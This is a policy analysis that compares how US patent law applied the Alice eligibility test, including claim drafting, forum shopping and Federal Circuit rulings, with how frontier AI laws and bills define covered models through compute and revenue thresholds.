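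An earlier, smaller count by IPWatchdog had suggested that Alice made patents longer. Descriptions in granted patents grew by about 242 words a year from 2010 to 2014 and by about 504 words a year from 2015 to 2017. Crouch's series covers a much longer period and includes applications that never became patents, so it is the better guide to the overall trend. It shows that Alice did not cause the general lengthening of patents.

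Software descriptions could have jumped in length without the change standing out in the average for the whole patent office. Kesan and Wang count about a quarter of all applications as software. If attorneys had added 1,000 words to every software description, the office-wide average would have risen by about 260 words. Descriptions were already growing by roughly 270 words a year, so the jump would have looked like one extra year of normal growth.

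A patent's scope depends on its claims, and granted claims changed after Alice. Chien and colleagues compared software patents with a baseline and found that the number of extra distinct words in their claims doubled, from 10 to 20. IPWatchdog reports a similar change across all granted patents. The average first claim shrank slightly between 2010 and 2014, to 247 words, then grew by 8.5% between 2015 and 2016 and by 16% the following year. The two findings are not fully independent, because Rocky Berndsen helped with both.

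Extra words usually narrow a claim, because a competitor infringes only by doing everything the claim lists. But the machine version of the fraud check adds a processor, a memory and a network connection, and real competitors would still infringe it, whereas most would not infringe the 64-bit version. A word count can't distinguish between the two additions. IPWatchdog warned that "meaningless expansion" could replace real limits as attorneys became more skilled at passing the Alice test.

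The increase in distinct words suggests that attorneys were adding new content and not just repeating themselves. Some of the narrowing probably came from examiners, since applicants often add limits to get past a rejection and the counts cover only granted patents. The effect on competitors is the same whoever caused it. Software claims probably did become somewhat narrower after Alice, although nobody has measured how many competitors fell outside the claims as a result.

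Patent law has another way to narrow claims that state only a result. Under Section 112(f), if a claim names a function without saying what performs it, examiners and judges read it as covering only the mechanism in the patent's description and its equivalents. A claim to "a module for detecting fraud" could cover only the check the applicant described or an equivalent. Chien and colleagues found that examiners raised this rule against 2.7% of software applications in early 2014 and 7.6% in late 2019, after a White House initiative on clearer claims and a 2015 Federal Circuit ruling. When examiners apply the rule, applicants gain very little by rewording a claim in broad functional terms.

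## Litigation records: choice of court and conflicting deciders

Patent applicants can steer an application towards a lenient examining unit, and patent owners who sue can pick a court that tends to favour them. Lawyers call this forum shopping. In 1982 Congress tried to stop it by sending all patent appeals to one court, but owners kept choosing among the trial courts.

### One court for patent appeals

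Before 1982, the loser of a patent suit appealed to the court of appeals for that region. The regional courts read the same statute differently, and some upheld patents much more readily than others. A patent owner would try to sue in a region where courts favored patents. A company that expected a suit could file first in a region where they didn't and ask the court there to declare the patent invalid, so the outcome could depend on which side filed first.

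Congress therefore created the Federal Circuit and gave it jurisdiction over patent appeals from the whole country. Patently-O (2017) describes the court's mandate as strengthening the patent system and making it uniform. Two regions can no longer apply different legal tests for years, so the reform did remove the divergence that worried Congress.

When a single court hears all patent appeals, any change in its position also applies nationwide at once. After the Federal Circuit adopted the generous State Street test in 1998, litigation over eligibility dropped nearly to zero, as Lemley and Zyontz (2021) note in *Does Alice Target Patent Trolls*. Under the old system, appeals courts in other regions could have kept a stricter test, and judges could have compared the results.

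### East Texas, Delaware, Waco and back

Patent owners still had a reason to choose their trial court, because the district judge sets the timetable and decides whether to rule on eligibility early. From 1990, the Federal Circuit read the venue rules, which determine where an owner may sue, to allow suits against a company almost anywhere it sold the product.

In 2015, patent owners filed 2,540 of the country's 5,819 patent suits (43.7%) in the Eastern District of Texas, a largely rural area, according to the legal analytics company Lex Machina. They could often pick the judge as well. A critic quoted in IPWatchdog's *RPX says NPE patent litigation increased in 2015* (2016) complained that every patent case filed in the town of Marshall went to one judge, Rodney Gilstrap, and that the district's rules differed from those almost anywhere else.

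The Supreme Court narrowed patent owners' choice of court in *TC Heartland v. Kraft Foods* (May 2017). An owner can now sue a company only where the company is incorporated, or where it has infringed the patent and has an established place of business. The Court restored its 1957 reading of the patent venue provision, whose wording had not changed since.

ABA Journal's *Patent lawsuits drop 21 percent in the Eastern District of Texas* reports that East Texas received 36% of the country's new patent suits in the 21 days before the ruling and 14% in the 21 days after it. Over the same period, the share filed in Delaware, where many companies are incorporated, rose from 8% to 22%. Within a few years the East Texas share had fallen to 10%, according to Finnegan.

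Patent owners filed 4,487 suits nationwide in the year before TC Heartland and 3,936 in the year after, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Litigation Shows Shift Towards Delaware, Decrease in High-Volume Plaintiff Filings* (2018). Some of the drop may be suits that were worth filing only in East Texas. But filings had been falling since 2015, so the ruling can't account for the whole drop.

Patent owners next favoured Waco, in the Western District of Texas. Many technology companies have offices in Austin, which is in the same district, so owners could sue them there under the new rule. Alan Albright, a former patent lawyer, became Waco's only federal judge in 2018 and changed the local rules for patent cases to shorten the time to trial (Casady, *Albright Expected to Announce Resignation from WDTX Bench*, 2026). After three years he was drawing nearly 25% of all new US patent suits, according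 to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Albright’s Exit to Reverberate Among Texas Patent Cases* (2026). The law professor Paul Gugliuzza told Bloomberg Law that Albright had a reputation for "forum selling", or trying to attract patent cases to his court.

In 2022 the Western District of Texas ordered Waco's patent cases spread among about a dozen judges. Many patent owners went back to East Texas. Owners filed 1,245 suits there in 2025, nearly double the 2023 number and more than in the Western District and Delaware combined, according to Finnegan. RPX's *Judge Gilstrap Was Still on Top in 2025* (2026) found that Gilstrap alone oversaw 19% of the country's new patent litigation that year. TC Heartland still limits where owners can sue, but companies with large operations in East Texas remain exposed to suits there.

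Companies that make their money from licensing patents are the most selective about where they sue. In Unified Patents' *Patent Dispute Report*, East Texas received 27.7% of all patent suits filed in 2025 but 44.2% of those brought by such companies. They have no factory or customers tying them to one place, so they can easily choose the court they like best.

The reforms of 2017 and 2022 each removed one feature that drew patent owners to a court, and owners soon found another court that offered something similar. Switching was easy because a suit filed in Delaware instead of Texas has the same claims and the same defendant. Whether an AI developer can change regulators as easily depends on how the law assigns jurisdiction, such as by where the company trains a model or where it offers one.

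### Did owners choose courts for their eligibility rulings?

Lemley and Zyontz collected every eligibility ruling they could find from district courts, and from the Federal Circuit on appeal, between July 2014 and June 2019. They counted only the last ruling at each level of a case, which left 808 rulings. The trial courts differed a great deal:

| Court | Eligibility rulings | Rulings against at least one patent |
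|---|---|---|
| Southern District of New York | 15 | 12 (80%) |
| All district courts | 646 | 366 (57%) |
| Eastern District of Texas | 92 | 36 (39%) |
| Western District of Texas | 17 | 6 (35%) |
| New Jersey | 14 | 4 (29%) |
| Federal Circuit | 162 | 144 (89%) |

Among the individual trial courts, only East Texas has a figure based on a reasonable number of rulings. In Lemley and Zyontz's model, which controls for industry, type of owner and date, the odds of a ruling against the patent were about two-thirds lower there than elsewhere. They advise caution because individual inventors and patent-licensing companies file disproportionately in East Texas, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the court from that of the owner. New Jersey's low rate of rulings against patents is probably due to its many biotechnology cases, since patents in that field survive more often.

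Lemley and Zyontz mention Albright's reputation for favouring patent owners, but their figure for West Texas is weak evidence about him because their data end about nine months after he became a judge.

A win for the owner in this table often means only that the judge postponed the question. About a fifth of the district court rulings found an eligibility challenge premature. Postponement still helps the owner. An early ruling of ineligibility ends the suit before the expensive exchange of evidence, while a defendant who has to wait for trial is under more pressure to settle. Owners are therefore drawn to courts that move quickly to trial and seldom decide eligibility early.

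Owners had other reasons to choose Texas. The Global Legal Post's *US district court patent filings hit 10-year high in 2025* cites a law firm's view that they favour the Eastern District because its judges have extensive patent trial experience and bring cases to trial quickly. Lawyers interviewed by Bloomberg Law praised Albright's clear procedures and said his knowledge of patent law gave them certainty. Damages matter too. Five of the ten highest patent awards of 2025 came from trials before Gilstrap, according to RPX. Nobody has measured how much eligibility rulings added to these attractions, and the filing figures don't separate their effect from the others.

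### Who lost their patents

Supporters of Alice often defend it as a cheap way to defeat "patent trolls", companies that buy patents and sue over them without making products. Lemley and Zyontz tested this by sorting the 808 rulings by type of patent owner. Judges invalidated a patent in 57.4% of the rulings involving product companies and 63.8% of those involving a group made up mostly of trolls, a difference that was not statistically significant. Individual inventors and the companies they founded lost in 73.4% of their rulings.

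Judges also found individuals' patents eligible less often, in 13.8% of rulings compared with 32.8% for product companies. After Lemley and Zyontz controlled for industry, date and court, individual owners were still about 14 percentage points more likely to lose.

Lemley and Zyontz can't say why. Individuals may have weaker inventions, or claim more than they invented, in which case the test is working as intended. They may also have had less money for good lawyers, both when they applied for the patent and when they sued. Lemley and Zyontz also found that the owners who filed the most patent suits were about 12 points less likely to lose on eligibility. This fits the second explanation, although experienced owners may also pick stronger patents. If drafting skill is part of the reason, a vague definition does the most harm to people who can't afford to adapt to it.

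### What the appeals court sees and what it publishes

The Federal Circuit is supposed to resolve differences between trial courts, but it sees a skewed selection of their rulings. A ruling that a patent is ineligible usually ends the case, and the owner can appeal at once. If the judge rejects or postpones the eligibility challenge, the case continues, and the parties often settle. Eligibility rulings against owners therefore reach the Federal Circuit sooner and more often than rulings in their favor.

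In Lemley and Zyontz's data, 18 of the 92 East Texas rulings (about 20%) reached the Federal Circuit, compared with 25% for all districts. The Federal Circuit sent back only 14 eligibility rulings in five years, with no more than two from any one district. Lemley and Zyontz saw no sign that it was trying to correct particular districts, and it had few opportunities to do so.

The skewed selection also helps explain why the Federal Circuit ruled against patents so much more often than trial judges did, but it probably doesn't explain the whole difference. District court outcomes were close to even from 2016, while the Federal Circuit's remained heavily against patent owners through 2019, when the data end.

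More than half of the Federal Circuit's eligibility decisions came without an explanation. Its Rule 36 allows a panel to uphold a ruling with the single word "AFFIRMED" and a citation to the rule. Gugliuzza and Lemley (2018), in *Can a Court Change the Law by Saying Nothing*, read the briefs in those cases to find out which ones concerned eligibility. They counted 104 eligibility decisions of all kinds in the three years after Alice:

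- Owners won 7 of the 33 decisions with precedential opinions, which bind later panels.
- They won 1 of the 17 with non-precedential opinions.
- They won none of the 54 one-word affirmances.

Patent owners won 7.7% of the time overall, but about 21% of the time in precedential opinions. Gugliuzza and Lemley discuss whether the court was hiding its rulings against patents, but think other explanations are more likely. Applicants and trial judges needed examples of software that was still eligible, so the court wrote an opinion nearly every time it found some. It also had very few wins for owners to affirm.

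By the study's own figures, the court or office tribunal below had fully upheld the patent in only 4 of the 104 cases, and the Federal Circuit affirmed 2 of those. The finding that owners received no one-word affirmances therefore rests on two cases. Written Description (2017), a patent law blog, objected that the finding does not by itself prove that one-word affirmances change the law. The finding does show that the published opinions were a poor guide to an owner's chances. An AI regulator that explained its decisions mainly when it exempted a model would mislead developers in the same way.

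The 1982 reform gave trial judges one set of precedents, but judges on the Federal Circuit still disagree with each other about how to apply them. *Patent Law 101* quotes one judge complaining, after the court deadlocked over Alice's patents, that results would depend on "the random selection of the panel". In a 2019 case about medical diagnostics, the court split 7–5 over eligibility and wrote eight opinions, according to Lemley and Zyontz.

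### When the office and the courts disagree

The 1982 reform also left the patent office free to read the law differently from the court that reviews it. The Federal Circuit owes the office's guidance no deference, because the office has no statutory authority to make binding rules on patentability, according to *Rulemaking § 101*. In Lemley and Zyontz's view, the office in effect told examiners to ignore Federal Circuit case law when it issued its 2019 guidance.

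In 2017 the Federal Circuit invalidated Cleveland Clinic's patents on testing for an enzyme associated with cardiovascular disease. To defend its newer patents on ways of detecting the enzyme, the clinic argued that the trial judge should have deferred to a worked example in which the patent office had treated a similar claim as eligible. In 2019 the Federal Circuit ruled against those patents too, saying that it greatly respected the office's expertise, but "we are not bound by its guidance" (quoted in Lemley and Zyontz). The worked example was older than the 2019 guidance, but the court's reasoning applies equally to both.

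Kasdan, Quevada and Violago (2020), in *Assessing 6 Years of Court And USPTO Alice Interpretations*, found the same conflict in software. Examiners had become more lenient under the USPTO's 2019 guidance, but between June 2014 and May 2020 the Federal Circuit upheld 82% of the district court rulings that software patents were ineligible. It also agreed with the USPTO's appeal board in all 16 appeals from findings of ineligibility.

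Those 16 appeals show only that the court agreed with the office's refusals. Gugliuzza and Lemley point out that an applicant can appeal a refusal, but nobody can appeal an examiner's decision to allow a patent. If examiners become too lenient, a court finds out only when somebody challenges a patent later, usually after the owner has sued. AI law could have the same problem. If a regulator wrongly decides that a model falls outside the definition, the developer has no reason to complain, so somebody else would need the right to challenge the decision.

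Few patents ever face that later challenge. *Alice's Aftermath* (Daily, 2017) cites estimates that about 1.5% of patents are ever involved in litigation or administrative review, and that perhaps a tenth of those get a decision on validity, which works out to roughly one patent in 670.

Many patents that a court would probably strike down remain in force. Daily reports an estimate by Ben Dugan, who used machine learning on examiners' Alice rejections to predict which existing patents would fail the test. Dugan concluded that the test would invalidate about 14% of all patents issued between 2001 and 2013, including about 70% of software patents. About a quarter of his method's flags were wrong, and it missed about a quarter of the patents it should have flagged.

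Litigated patents also differ from unlitigated ones, so the Federal Circuit's 89% can't be applied to all software patents. For most software patents, the examiner's decision is the only ruling on eligibility, even if a court would have disagreed with it.

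## The texts of frontier AI laws and bills

Lawmakers included a number in their definitions of frontier AI, which the patent terms "abstract idea" and "technical" never had. Each definition also contains words that somebody has to interpret. Earlier drafts of most of the laws and bills show what lawmakers tried and then removed.

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act became law that December, and Illinois's SB 315 followed in 2026. Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, but members introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. By early December they had revised it and introduced two competing bills, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act.

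The table compares the main definitions. Its last row is a proposal from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and later turned the proposal into a draft bill.

| Law or proposal | Kind of model | Compute | Who has the heaviest duties | Who may change the compute figure | Who settles disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "General-purpose AI model": significant generality, wide range of distinct tasks | Above 10^25, presumed to pose systemic risk | Any provider of such a model, whatever its revenue | European Commission, up or down, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The Commission, then the EU courts |
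| California SB 53 | "Foundation model": broad data, general output, wide range of tasks | Above 10^26 | Developers with revenue above $500 million a year | The legislature, after a yearly reassessment | State courts |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | California's wording | Above 10^26 | As in California | The legislature | State courts |
| Illinois SB 315 | California's wording | Above 10^26 | As in California | The legislature | State courts |
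| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Nearly California's wording | Above 10^26 | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | A Commerce Department official, upwards only | Federal courts in Washington, D.C., for emergency orders |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Any AI model | Above 10^25 | Developers with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending a year | An agency would review the criteria every year | Several options, including a lawsuit by the agency |

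### The EU's presumption

The EU Act defines a general-purpose AI model, with no numerical threshold, as one that shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has these capabilities.

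A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission that its model meets the test. It can argue at the same time that its model is an exception and does not pose systemic risk. The Commission decides, and the provider can challenge the decision in the EU courts. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations, using criteria such as its benchmark results and number of users.

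The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities will probably diverge from its presumption that models trained with more than 10^25 operations have them. The definition is relative to the best models, so it rises as they improve, while the threshold stays the same. In 2024, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations was near the frontier. A developer who trains one today has a much better argument that it falls short of the most advanced models, and that argument gets stronger every year. If the Commission accepts such arguments, the Act will cover fewer of the models above 10^25 without any change to its text. If the Commission rejects them, the presumption will work much like a fixed threshold.

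The Commission can amend the figure through a delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member governments objects. Maldonado points out in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the Act expressly cites algorithmic and hardware efficiency as reasons to amend it. Of the laws now in force, only the EU Act lets the regulator change the figure without a vote on new legislation.

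The Commission has already changed a different threshold through guidance. The Act gives no number for "general-purpose", so in April 2025 the Commission proposed 10^22 operations as an indicator for models that can generate text or images. Its final guidelines, published that July, raised the figure to 10^23 and applied it to models that can generate language or turn text into images or video. A speech transcription model can exceed 10^23 operations and still not count as general-purpose, because it performs only one narrow task.

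Under the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For an original trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25 operations of further training, which very few companies would use for fine-tuning. If the company doesn't know the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold.

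Neither the 10^23 indicator nor the one-third rule is in the Act. Both come from the guidelines, which, like the US patent office's guidance, do not bind the courts, so a developer that relied on them could still lose in court. The tenfold change in the indicator between April and July 2025 also shows how easily an agency can change the boundaries of a class that the legislature defined without a numerical threshold.

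### One wording in three states

California defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training takes more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The EU counts only floating-point operations. Because California also counts integer operations, developers cannot stay under its threshold by training with integer arithmetic.

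In California, any model trained with more compute than the legal threshold counts as a frontier model. Its developer cannot argue that the model is weaker than its compute suggests, though developers can make that argument in the EU. Every developer of a frontier model must publish information about it and report serious incidents, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework.

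New York and Illinois use the same definition, so a developer gains little by choosing one of the three states over another. But each developer first decides whether a state's law covers it, and a court is likely to review that decision only if the state sues. The three states' courts could then interpret the same words differently, as the regional appeals courts did with patent law before 1982. No court like the Federal Circuit could reconcile their interpretations, because each state's highest court has the last word on that state's law.

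### What lawmakers took out

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law was SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. An early version also covered models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations if their developers expected them to perform as well as a model trained with that much compute in 2024. The forum post *Thoughts on SB 1047* explains that this clause was meant to allow for algorithmic improvements. It would have kept the law aimed at a fixed level of ability as training became more efficient. Legislators removed the clause before they passed the bill, so the final version defined covered models by compute and cost.

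The successor bill, SB 53, also narrowed as it moved through the legislature. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) lists changes that answered opponents' objections. The revenue floor for the heaviest duties rose from $100 million to $500 million, and the bill stopped covering foundation models below the compute threshold. Legislators also deleted the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a developer by regulation.

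That last deletion is the most relevant to the patent comparison. Under the final law, a state agency reassesses the definitions each year, but only the legislature can change them, just as only Congress can amend Section 101. The yearly reassessment makes it easier to see when legislators have neglected the definitions, but it does not require them to act.

Maldonado reports that New York's RAISE Act originally covered models whose compute had cost more than $100 million, as well as distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a stronger model. The version legislators passed in June 2025 covered a distilled model if it was made from a frontier model and its own compute cost more than $5 million. Amendments in March 2026 replaced the definition with California's, removing both the cost floor and the distillation rule.

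Removing the cost floor widened the law slightly, because training costs fall over time and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations may one day cost less than $100 million. Removing the distillation rule narrowed it far more, since distillation can pass on much of a large model's ability with a fraction of the compute. New York may only have wanted the same text as California, but a judge deciding whether the amended Act covers distilled models would probably still take the deletion of the distillation rule as evidence that it does not.

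Lobbying may explain much of this narrowing. CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared state and international rules in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones that matched industry practice became law. Unlike the sponsors of the 1967 patent bill, legislators in California and New York had found workable wording for the harder cases before they dropped it.

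### The FRONTIER Act's July text

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a June 2026 discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). One of them, Scott Franklin, said it covered only the "handful of companies" building the most powerful models (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

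The June draft applied a revenue test even to the basic category of frontier developer, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, recalls its author's complaint that a well-funded lab with no revenue could have trained frontier models without any obligations under the draft.

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), drops the revenue test for the basic category, which carries only the lightest duties. Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or started to, must publish a report on it and report incidents. A "large" developer must also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year, but a developer counts as large only if it has both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months. A laboratory that spends $5 billion and sells nothing therefore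 still avoids the framework and the audit.

The bill adds together the money of a developer and its affiliates, which should stop a company from avoiding the heavier duties by moving its training to a small subsidiary. But it defines an affiliate as an entity that controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with another "through an intermediary". Business laws normally cover both direct and indirect control. Read literally, this definition leaves out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly, which is the simplest arrangement. A judge might well correct for the omission, but a company could argue for the literal reading.

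An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the bill's compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them, and would have to review them at least every two years. The official would have to target the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Those advances are a reason to lower the compute threshold, but if dangerous models started to appear below 10^26, Congress would have to make the change.

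The bill addresses distilled models more in its emergency powers than in its definition. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless the order provides otherwise, it would also apply to any later model trained "in substantial part" on the restricted model's outputs, weights or internal representations. The drafters evidently knew that models derived from a dangerous model can also be dangerous. But developers of a small model distilled from a frontier model would have no duties for it under the bill until the government restricted the original model, and then only if they made the small model after the order.

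A developer could challenge a final emergency order only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., with an appeal to the D.C. Circuit. That would prevent developers from shopping for a favourable trial court, as patent owners do. The court could set an order aside if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, a standard that usually gives the agency considerable discretion. Other disputes could arise in other courts. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that the US Attorney General and state attorneys general who opt in could seek penalties for breaches of the reporting and audit rules. A developer could respond by denying that its model was a frontier model.

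### The December bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that all include a new regulator in the Commerce Department, evaluations of advanced models, and a government power to block dangerous ones. It also reports that Obernolte is no longer formally on Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent verifiers. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government standards before internal or external use. Its sponsors, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety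 Legislation* (2026)) and then a discussion draft.

SAFE would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or how many resources they put into developing them. Most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months. Even at the slowest efficiency gain cited earlier, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by roughly two-thirds in that time, so a threshold that matched the frontier at enactment could be well out of date when the duties began.

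The stronger bills also make classification matter more to developers. Publishing a framework is a small burden for a large developer, so few would redesign a model to avoid it. A licence requirement that could delay a release by months is worth more effort to avoid. Patent applicants likewise worked hardest to avoid the business-method units.

### Who would Anthropic's line catch?

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft classified models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 17 October David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, attacked this definition, asking whether that was still the frontier and warning that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon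 Valley".

He is right that a company needs far less money to reach 10^25 than 10^26, and that the cost will keep falling. But whether start-ups would be covered depends much more on the second half of the definition. The underlying proposal, which Anthropic (2026) published in June, covers a developer only if it develops models above 10^25 and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

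*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, describes the draft as a translation of the June proposal into legislative language. If the draft kept the proposal's financial threshold, a start-up with $40 million in revenue and a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would have no obligations, and Sacks's forecast would be badly exaggerated. If the draft used only the compute threshold, his forecast would be reasonable, because more and more companies will be able to afford 10^25 operations.

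With the money test in place, the lower figure mostly affects large companies. It would cover their models between 10^25 and 10^26, which all three state laws leave out. That would help regulators substantially if developers learn to do more with less training compute, and it would add no burden for small firms.

Safety advocates objected to other parts of the draft. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The harm also had to exceed $1 billion or involve the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department. The Federal Circuit also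 does not defer to the patent office's guidance. Under FRONTIER's more deferential standard, courts would usually uphold the agency's reading.

Hashim also complains that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The June proposal had recommended reviewing who is covered at least once a year and suggested that a capability test might eventually replace the compute figure.

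### Four models under five definitions

Four invented models show how the definitions differ. Suppose the developers release all of them in Europe and in all three states.

- Model A took 2 × 10^26 operations. Its developer earns $3 billion a year and spends $5 billion a year on AI.
- Model B took 5 × 10^25 operations and comes from the same company.
- Model C took 2 × 10^26 operations. Its developer has no revenue and spends $1.5 billion a year on AI.
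- Model D took 8 × 10^24 operations, at a compute cost of $10 million. The developer of Model A distilled it from that model.

| | EU AI Act | Current state laws | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | FRONTIER, July text | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Presumed systemic risk | Covered, full duties | Covered | Covered, full duties | Covered |
| Model B | Presumed systemic risk | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
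| Model C | Presumed systemic risk | Covered, lighter duties | Covered | Covered, lighter duties | Covered |
| Model D | No presumption, but the Commission could designate it | Not covered | Covered | Not covered, unless made after an emergency order against Model A | Probably not covered |

Of the five texts, only the original RAISE Act would have automatically covered Model D at the highest level of duty, and New York has replaced that version. In the EU, Model D would still be a general-purpose model, subject to that class's basic duties, including technical documentation.

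Most of these cells depend on compute and money, whereas the Alice test requires interpreting vague words. Two lawyers with the same figures would reach the same answers, but they could still disagree about how to calculate compute, because the laws differ on which operations count.

### What the laws leave to words

The compute thresholds in the US laws apply only to foundation models, and one part of that definition depends on what the developer designed the model to do. So far, the developers who can afford 10^26 operations have mostly trained general models, so this part has had little effect. A company that used that much compute on a model for biology or chip design could argue that it had not designed the model "for generality of output". The phrase "designed for" gives developers room to redescribe their models, much as software patent applicants redescribed their inventions.

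The compute total is harder to determine when a developer fine-tunes somebody else's model. FRONTIER counts the original training run plus any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other substantial modification the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", and California's law has almost the same sentence. Suppose a small firm downloads an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and uses a tiny amount of compute to adapt it. The firm's own compute is far below the threshold, so it has trained a frontier model only if the original run counts toward its total. The EU settles this with its one-third rule, which has no equivalent in US law.

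FRONTIER also defines "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature or releasing the weights, that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. This definition makes sense as a trigger for a new report but makes little sense in the compute count, because releasing weights uses no training operations. The bill would give the Under Secretary 180 days to write criteria, so agency rules would determine what the term means in practice.

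The definitions of "catastrophic risk" combine numerical thresholds with qualitative terms. California and FRONTIER both set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", and the model must "materially contribute" to the harm. FRONTIER excludes harm from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form elsewhere, so a developer could argue after an attack that a determined person would have found the instructions in a library.

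The risk must also come from a frontier developer's frontier model, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations cannot pose a catastrophic risk in the legal sense, even if it could help someone make a biological weapon. The compute threshold therefore limits the scope of "catastrophic risk", the only term in the bill that refers directly to danger.

The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that the EU's duty to report serious incidents depends on how "serious incident" is defined. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and the institute thinks uncertainty about the definition may be part of the reason. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). OpenAI's models are clearly above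 the 10^25 threshold, so this early dispute is about a term that applies after a model has been classified.

Renaming a technology does not necessarily change what a law covers. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order did not change the legal definition. FRONTIER uses a 2020 statute's definition of "artificial intelligence", so the order did not alter its scope. The new name could still cause confusion, because "superintelligence" normally means a system far beyond human ability. An official could easily read a rule about "Super Intelligence" as applying only to such systems.

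### Overlap and the fate of state law

The developer of Model A would answer to the European Commission and three states. The laws have similar requirements but differ in the details. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York allows 72 hours. A company can meet the strictest deadline everywhere, so the overlap mainly adds compliance work. It would become a conflict if courts in different places disagreed on whether an event was an incident or a model was covered.

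Federal bills have dealt with the overlap by pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. The June draft would have overridden for three years any state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model, according to Roll Call (2026). It would not have affected laws on how people use AI.

The sponsors narrowed that clause over seven weeks of discussions. Capitol Releases, a site that collects congressional press statements, notes that the advocacy group Public Knowledge moved from opposing the draft to endorsing the bill. The July text bars states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. It preserves general laws, rules for people who use AI, child protection laws, and states' own purchasing rules.

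The July clause covers a narrower subject, but it drops the three-year limit and would last until Congress repealed it. It forbids "new substantive obligations", so a lawyer could argue that it doesn't reach SB 53, which predates the bill. Trahan's office says in its summary that the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws, so the sponsors plainly meant to displace them. Courts that go by a statute's text give such summaries limited weight.

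FRONTIER's pre-emption clause covers the reporting of incidents involving "an AI model" of any size. A state apparently could not require a developer to report a serious incident with a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, although FRONTIER itself would impose no duty in that case. Pre-emption would therefore extend beyond the federal definition and leave some models that neither the states nor the federal government could easily regulate.

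Anthropic's leaked draft would override similar state laws. Hashim says it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's June proposal had asked for much less pre-emption, with any doubt resolved in favour of the states, and Cimino promised to revise the draft to match that proposal. OpenAI proposed a variant, which the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) calls "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy the state laws into federal law and then pre-empt the states. The wording that California's legislature adopted in 2025, which omits distilled models, would then apply nationally.

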